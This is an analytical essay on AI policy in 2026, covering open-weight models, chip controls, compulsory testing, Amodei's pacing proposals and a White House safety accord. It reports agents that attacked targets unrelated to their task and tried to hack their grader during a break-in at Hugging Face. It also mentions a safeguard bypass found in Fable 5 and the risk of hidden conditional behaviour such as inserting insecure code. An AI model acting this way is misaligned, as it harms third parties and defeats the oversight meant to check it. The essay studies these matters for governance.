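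In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei accepted much of the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they help competition. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Instead of a ban, he proposed keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and testing all sufficiently capable models.

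In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology site Techdirt accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. He expects an open model to become basic infrastructure for software, as the free operating system Linux did, so he thinks American restrictions would ensure that developers build on Chinese models. He considers distillation a way of learning from published results rather than theft, and thinks Anthropic is badly placed to complain about it after training on pirated books.

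The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it doesn't refute the safety argument, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could be sensible even if the company proposing the test would profit. Masnick's point about infrastructure is stronger, and it applies mainly to models that would pass such a test. If the tests exempted weaker models, as Amodei suggested, most businesses could keep using open models. The tests would affect the most capable open models much more, since those would have to pass without most of their safeguards.

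### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objected to open weights on economic grounds. He warned that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The concern is that companies will stop investing in frontier models if others soon give away models that are almost as good.

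Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $300 million a month, after running costs, until an equally good open model appears. The developer makes a profit of $1 billion if its lead lasts ten months, but loses $500 million if it lasts only five. Faced with such losses, private investors might withdraw and leave governments to pay for frontier training, which may be what Ball meant by communism.

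The example exaggerates the danger, because some customers will keep paying for convenience, support or safeguards after an open model catches up. A smaller return would also slow frontier development, which people who want a pause might welcome, unless the company saved money by cutting safety research first. So Ball's argument is a good reason to restrict open weights only if you want frontier development to continue at full speed.

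Releasing open weights also makes commercial sense for companies short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so it reaches far more users than Moonshot could serve.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report. They found that American companies were already using Chinese open models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that no American open model matched them on price and performance. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen models from the Chinese company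 Alibaba, handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairmen compared this with the spread of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, through American phone networks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

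The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Network equipment needs updates from its maker and may send data back to it. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for Qwen and runs its copies on servers in the United States, so Alibaba can't switch them off. A company can also replace a model more easily than a phone mast, though it would have to test and adapt the new one. The more serious concern is hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code under certain conditions. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss this.

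That seems a good enough reason to avoid a supplier influenced by a hostile government for sensitive systems. But an equally capable American open model would be just as useful to criminals as a Chinese one. The House proposals address dependence and espionage, but do little about the misuse that worries people who want to limit open weights in general.

### Six ways to limit open models

The main policies under discussion differ in whom they affect and in how easily an American court might strike them down.

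| Policy | Whom it stops directly | Effect on criminals | Free-speech problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on business use | Law-abiding companies | Almost none | Moderate |
| Limits on hosting | Businesses and casual users | Some, for the largest models | Moderate |
| Licence to publish | Publishers within the country | Denies them new domestic models | Serious |
| Equal testing | Developers whose models fail | Same, if failure blocks release | Serious, if failure blocks release |
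| Chip controls | Chinese developers | Delay | Very small |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy closed models | Delay | Small |

A ban on business use misses criminals because, as Amodei said, they are unlikely to be legitimate companies. It could also hurt American researchers, who would lose models that everyone else could still study. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, adds that the ban might undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

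Limits on hosting would forbid websites to distribute certain weights, or cloud companies to run them. Stopping downloads is nearly hopeless once copies exist abroad. Keeping cloud companies from running the models may work better than it first appears, at least for very large ones. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would require 18 H100 chips. Those would cost more than $500,000, so most criminals would have to rent them, and a cloud company that checked its customers could refuse to serve them.

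Criminals might still find a careless host in another country. The barrier also wouldn't last, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within about a year. Even so, a rule that delayed easy criminal access by some months would give defenders more time to fix their systems.

A licence to publish would be more effective against misuse, because it works before any copy exists. But it covers only publishers the government can reach. The United States could stop OpenAI from releasing another gpt-oss, but not Moonshot from releasing another K3. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues similarly that export rules can help only at the right chokepoints.

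Equal testing has the same geographical limit. Its advantage over a general licence is that it restricts only models that fail, and it also applies to closed models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks reportedly doesn't cover open models yet. A government that tested only closed models would leave out the ones nobody can withdraw after release. Anthropic's proposed bill would make testing compulsory for both kinds.

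### Chips and distillation

Chip controls are meant to keep foreign developers from training dangerous models. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Unlike rules about publishing models, the controls would slow the development of secret military models as well as open ones.

The record of the export controls is mixed. Chinese companies kept releasing better models despite them, as Just Security points out, but the controls have also been leaky. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, claims that Moonshot broke the export rules by using Nvidia chips for K3. If he is right, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement more than of a bad policy. Moonshot's shortage of capacity in July suggests that chips remain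 scarce in China. The scarcity may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights, since others can then run the models on their own chips.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Developers can fight distillation by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk. The industry letter asked officials to act against unlawful copying with targeted laws and to leave ordinary distillation alone, because developers use it widely to improve and test their own models.

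It is uncertain how much of K3's performance distillation explains. Anthropic's Fable 5, from which Moonshot supposedly copied, came out in June and was unavailable from 12 to 30 June, so the public had access to it for less than a month before K3's launch. Masnick doubts that this was long enough. Ball, whose employer would benefit from a crackdown, also wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness in hacking as a sign of copying. Copying could cause this weakness because closed models often refuse to answer questions about hacking, which leaves less to copy, but K3 could be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

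Both policies can only give defenders more time, and neither affects weights that are already public. If they extended a six-month gap to a year, defenders would have that year to prepare, but an attacker would still get the model afterwards.

### Whether weights are speech

Some critics think the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects the publication of weights. They rely on a case from the 1990s in which a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled that its source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Two other appeals courts then ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, though one of them still upheld an order against distributing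 a program that unlocked DVDs.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. Weights are mainly used to make a computer do something. He borrows an analogy from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr: a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. Even then, he thinks the government could win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

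Other lawyers disagree. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test to restrict them. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for weights that mainly run software. It is weaker for language models, because people use them to produce and receive text, and a ban on the weights might be the only thing preventing people from using a particular model. No court has settled the question.

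In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove that the film was unlawful. An AI regulator could work under similar rules, with a deadline for each test and published grounds for refusal. This would also reduce the danger of political favouritism.

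*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) seems to make a ban on business use of Chinese models easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but the government would need a different justification. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, relying on the risk that China would obtain data about 170 million American users. A company that runs Chinese weights on its own servers need not send any data to China. Chip controls largely avoid free-speech questions because they restrict hardware. Action against distillation would usually raise few because it would mostly enforce contracts and rules against fraud.

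The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at home, which none of these American limits can do. Uren thinks it won't tolerate increasingly dangerous open models for long, and in July there were reports that it might restrict their export. In October it proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools for finding security flaws. Moonshot didn't build K3 for either task, but a general model like it can help with both, so the effect on open weights will depend on whether Chinese officials apply the rules to general models.

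## June to December 2026: compulsory testing and a slower pace

American officials were arguing about compulsory tests for American models before Kimi K3 appeared. A draft presidential order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May. In the order he signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers to volunteer for testing.

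The testing part of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers only hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer can also help choose those partners, such as a power company that could use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get it.

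Officials can't use the order to delay a release, and one clause bars them from using it to impose compulsory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes it as significant because it is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. If Congress later makes tests compulsory, some of them will already exist. Secret tests are also harder for developers to prepare for, though outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, the voluntary reviews began in early August on terms that were still unclear a month later.

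### How the government stopped Fable 5

Ten days after the voluntary order, the administration issued a compulsory one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, confirms that an export control directive caused the shutdown. Americans lost access too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately.

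According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were alarmed because Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic had first replied that other models could find the same flaws. It says its tests supported this, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. This is the company's own account, but it also says that CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

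Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. A regulator with the power to block models would need a similar scale, or it might stop a release over a flaw that every rival's model shares.

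### Testing modelled on aviation

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for outside testing in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan would let an evaluator examine a model but not block it. Anthropic published its plan eight days later, along with an essay by Dario Amodei calling for tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it.

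In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes roughly this procedure:

1. The developer tests its models for the four dangers that Amodei named: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It publishes a report on the risks at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, examines the developer's most capable models, asks questions and publishes a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.
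3. A government agency checks that the reports are complete and that the evaluator was qualified, independent and had enough time and access.
4. If any of that is missing, or if the developer or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency can seek fines or stop further releases. In extreme cases it can restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic is less firm about the last two steps than Amodei's essay suggests. It presents them as options and says governments could begin with something lighter. In one version, the agency would have to sue the developer and couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk. That would make political favouritism harder, but an agency with secret intelligence about a planned attack would have to wait for somebody else to find the danger.

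The plan covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These conditions spare small firms the cost of compliance. But a start-up below both financial thresholds could publish the weights of a very capable model without testing it.

Anthropic also tries to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, much as researchers assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why independent evaluation matters. The FAA had full power to ground the plane, but it had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing and relied on the company to report problems before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

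The comparison with aircraft is also limited because a frontier model can harm strangers during a test, as people learned the next month, whereas a test flight mostly endangers the crew.

### The swarm at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face did little damage and hurt nobody, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about how OpenAI's models had behaved. Many agents, or copies of a model acting on their own, worked together as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei thinks more capable agents with the same attitudes could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

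He gives no calculation for this forecast, but the incident does show a gap in the June plans. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report the risks of models they use internally, but the power to block applies to deployment, not to training or tests.

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month. Its signatories wanted the US government's help because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Sam Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further in December 2025, when he called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI by limiting its supply of computing power.

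Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", Gulf News reported. Amodei published his essay a few days later.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei's other reason for slowing down, besides the break-in, is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

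He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

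Nora Belrose argued much the same in 2023, though some researchers still had plenty to do with GPT-4 at the time. One danger is that the same argument can be made every year, since next year's models will teach researchers even more than this year's. Amodei has to answer that next year's models may also be too dangerous to study, which is easier to believe after the break-in.

His own figures imply a much slower pace. If the critical level of capability is D months away at the present speed, and researchers need E extra months, progress has to fall to D/(D + E) of its present speed. If D is between 6 and 12 months, as for his botnet, and E is one or two years, companies would have to slow to between a half and a fifth of their present speed. The critical level may be further off than the botnet, in which case a milder slowdown would be enough.

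The essay proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its models, training methods and staff, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

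Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and said he would accept similar outside oversight. In their replies, neither man gave a date or a limit on what his company would train.

### What outside evaluators can find out

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, thinks embedded evaluators won't work without a government behind them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

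He also asks who will pay them. Anthropic advertises junior posts at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the company's backers pay evaluators equally well, they won't be independent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator. On 20 October it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's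 methods would detect a higher risk.

Karpf's fear that an evaluator would be reluctant to criticise the company doesn't fit this review well, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these convinced it that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Most disclosure laws provide only the published report, which would have given readers too favourable a view.

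Access let METR check the company's reasoning and look at what the company's monitors had missed, but METR had no method for establishing that a model has no hidden aims. Reassurance based on models' limited capability also stops being valid as they improve, which they are doing quickly.

Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency probably could not have acted on METR's verdict. The reports existed, and METR found the risk low, though it thought the evidence of safety was poor. As long as METR was qualified and independent and had enough time and access, none of the conditions for blocking a model would apply. The framework lets an agency stop a model that an evaluator finds dangerous, but it doesn't require a developer to prove that its model is safe. A rule requiring proof would avoid this problem, but it might have stopped every frontier model in 2026.

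### Competition law

Amodei admits that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

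A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. AI companies that agreed to delay a training run would probably also argue that competition endangers the public, and they might well lose.

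Companies are still allowed to ask jointly for a law that imposes the same limit on all of them, and they would then need no agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act also lets the government grant protection from antitrust suits to some voluntary agreements made for national defence.

An agreed slowdown could also serve the companies' own interests too well. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf notes that when Amodei wrote this, Anthropic was leading the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit on speed protects whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for a government to write the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

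Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. But Karpf is right that the government needn't wait for new laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wanted the agency to use its existing powers more aggressively. A month later the agency confirmed its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

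### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any capability level. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the accord's terms. The companies also promised protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

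Nothing in the accord slows anyone down, and on the same day Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for reviews by their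 boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled. An auditor could help write the standards, but a company could also pick a lenient one. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. A company that falsely claims to have met the terms could still be charged with deceiving consumers.

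The table compares the American plans of these months, including the one that Amodei published in November.

| | June executive order | Anthropic's June framework | September accord | Amodei's November principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside examiner | Government | Independent evaluator | Auditor the company hires | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
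| Power to block a release | None | Yes, in several possible forms | None | Yes |
| Power to block training | None | None | None | Yes |

### The November principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

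Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. In principle, this would close the gap that the break-in exposed. But officials would still have to recognise a dangerous training run in advance, and METR's review suggests that even a finished model is hard to judge.

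Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. He disagrees with people who think liability is enough to ensure safety and asks for "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is usually more critical of Amodei, agrees.

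Steven Shavell's theory of liability also supports the combination. But Amodei asks for liability based on fault, which gives developers less reason to look for new precautions than the strict liability Gabriel Weil wants.

He would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay came out shortly before control of Washington was due to shift, as calls for restrictions were growing. Companies that want a single set of rules are harder to persuade to accept a federal minimum that states could exceed, but letting states exceed it would limit the damage from a weak federal law.

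### A speed limit on self-improvement

AI companies have used AI to write code and filter data for years. In the extreme case, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human understanding what the models were doing. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

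A simple model shows how the wait would work. Suppose that research for the next model would take W days with the old model's help, and that the new model makes research s times as fast. Without a wait, the research takes W/s days. With a wait of w days, shorter than W, researchers spend w days working at the old speed and then do the rest at the new one:

time with the wait = w + (W − w)/s

extra time = w(1 − 1/s)

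| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Extra time with a 14-day wait | Extra time with a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore slows development only a little while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. In an extreme case where W is 20 days and s is 10, the next model would arrive after 2 days without a wait, but after almost 15 days with a 14-day wait. That is sensible for a speed limit, and nobody has to predict when the dangerous moment will come.

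The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the rule's weak point, because a developer could split one big improvement into ten small ones, none of them significant, and use each immediately. To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure improvement since the last model that completed its waiting period, much as a regulator of open weights has to add up the risk from successive releases. Inspectors would also have to see which model each research team was using, so the rule depends on having evaluators inside the company.

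### What Anthropic delayed and what OpenAI promised

Anthropic took two steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of future models.

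The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Still, finding flaws that a thief or a misbehaving model could use is a reasonable answer to people who asked in 2023 what anyone would do with the time from a pause.

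OpenAI made fewer measurable commitments. Altman promised outside oversight, and the accord requires a safety team and an auditor, but none of these would limit how fast the company develops models.

Critics found Anthropic's steps too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and his colleagues calculated the delays with their own model of how AI speeds up research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

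These are the middle values of wide ranges, and Lifland says the model may understate the effect of the training delay. He also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a six-week delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level.

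The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

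Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying in front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this a race to the top. But staying in front also makes the other companies go faster, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. These concessions weaken his case for leading, unless he has other reasons to want Anthropic in front.

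Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If a slowdown has to come first, he would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities before they have adequate safeguards. His method interferes less with companies whose safety work is going well, but somebody has to judge whether it is, whereas inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power just by counting chips and hours. After METR's review, Lifland's argument seems stronger for the next year or so.

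### The cost of slowing down

The opposite complaint is that even modest limits would do too much harm. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* argues that America must lead the world in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so delay could lead to deaths as well as economic losses.

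The delays now under discussion look justified despite the deaths they would cause. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, as Charles Jones assumes, a two-month delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.08% of the population. Counting only deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, removing a hundredth of the risk would be more than enough.

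Competition with China is a more serious difficulty. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed the most advanced American systems by 3.5 to 5 months, it would use up much of the American lead, which most estimates in 2026 put at 4 to 8 months. Slower American progress would also hold back Chinese companies a little, since some of them learn from American models through distillation. Amodei thinks the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and supports three bills to tighten chip controls. He also welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington agreed with Beijing in September. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which is longer than any lead the controls could plausibly produce, so he thinks China would have to slow down as well.
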